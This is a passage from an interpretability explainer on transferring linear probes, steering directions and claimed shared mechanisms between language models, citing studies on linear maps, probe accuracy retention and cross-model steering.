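| Transferring a monitor | Whatever reads the concept | Accuracy in the second model on the texts it will have to monitor |
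| Transferring a steering intervention | Effects on the output | Steering in the second model, with side effects held equal |
| Claiming a shared mechanism | Inputs, effects and the connections between steps | Activation and causal tests for each step, then swaps of intermediate values |

A monitor reads a model's activations and flags some property of the text, such as whether an answer is false. It only has to detect the property, so the features it reads don't need to have the same causal effects in both models. It may not need matching dictionary features either. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) found that SAEs didn't transfer between models without further training. But after a linear map connected the two models' vectors, a probe (a direction trained to detect a property) from Pythia-70M was about as accurate in Pythia-160M as one trained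 there. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) instead represents each text by how it relates to a fixed set of example texts in the same model. This gives two models comparable coordinates even if their vectors have different numbers of dimensions, so the same probe can be used in both.

The direction that best detects a concept needn't be the one that best changes it through steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. They adjusted the strength of each direction so that it changed predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. For both concepts in all three models, the best direction for steering was not the best for detection.

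They also moved probes and steering directions between models, using linear maps that they fitted on neutral text. If $M_{A \to B}$ predicts B's vectors from A's, and $M_{B \to A}$ does the reverse, then a steering direction $\delta$ and a probe $w$ transfer as

$$\delta_B = M_{A \to B}\,\delta_A, \qquad w_B = M_{B \to A}^{\top}\,w_A$$

A steering direction is a change to A's vector, so the map from A to B can translate it directly. A probe has to score B's vectors. Applying the transpose of the B-to-A map to the probe gives the same scores as translating each vector back to A and using the original probe there.

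Transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the target probe's performance above chance. For example, if B's own probe scored 0.90 on a scale where chance is 0.50, a transferred probe that kept 85% would score 0.84. The transferred steering direction kept less of its effect than the probe did in 11 of 12 comparisons. But only three of the 12 met the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance for a clear classification, so this is a tendency rather than a firm result.

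Steering can transfer much better in other settings. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports tests on 56 pairs of language models from different families. In late layers, vectors mapped from another model raised the log probability of a target word by 17.6, compared with 17.3 for the receiving model's own vectors. Those vectors promote a single word from a layer close to the output, and that effect may transfer more easily than truthfulness. A researcher who finds a feature with the right label in a second model should therefore test its effects there before steering with it.

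A claim about a shared mechanism requires the most evidence. The two grouping projects offer a plausible case. Both found a group for Texas, the intermediate step in the Dallas question, one in Gemma and one in Llama, and changing that group affected the answer in each model. To show that the models use the same steps, a researcher would have to give them identical prompts and replace the Texas group's activations with those of a California group in each. If both models then answered "Sacramento", that would be evidence that the state group has the same function in both. She would also need to show that changing the city in the prompt changes the state group, and that the answer stays the same when this change is blocked.
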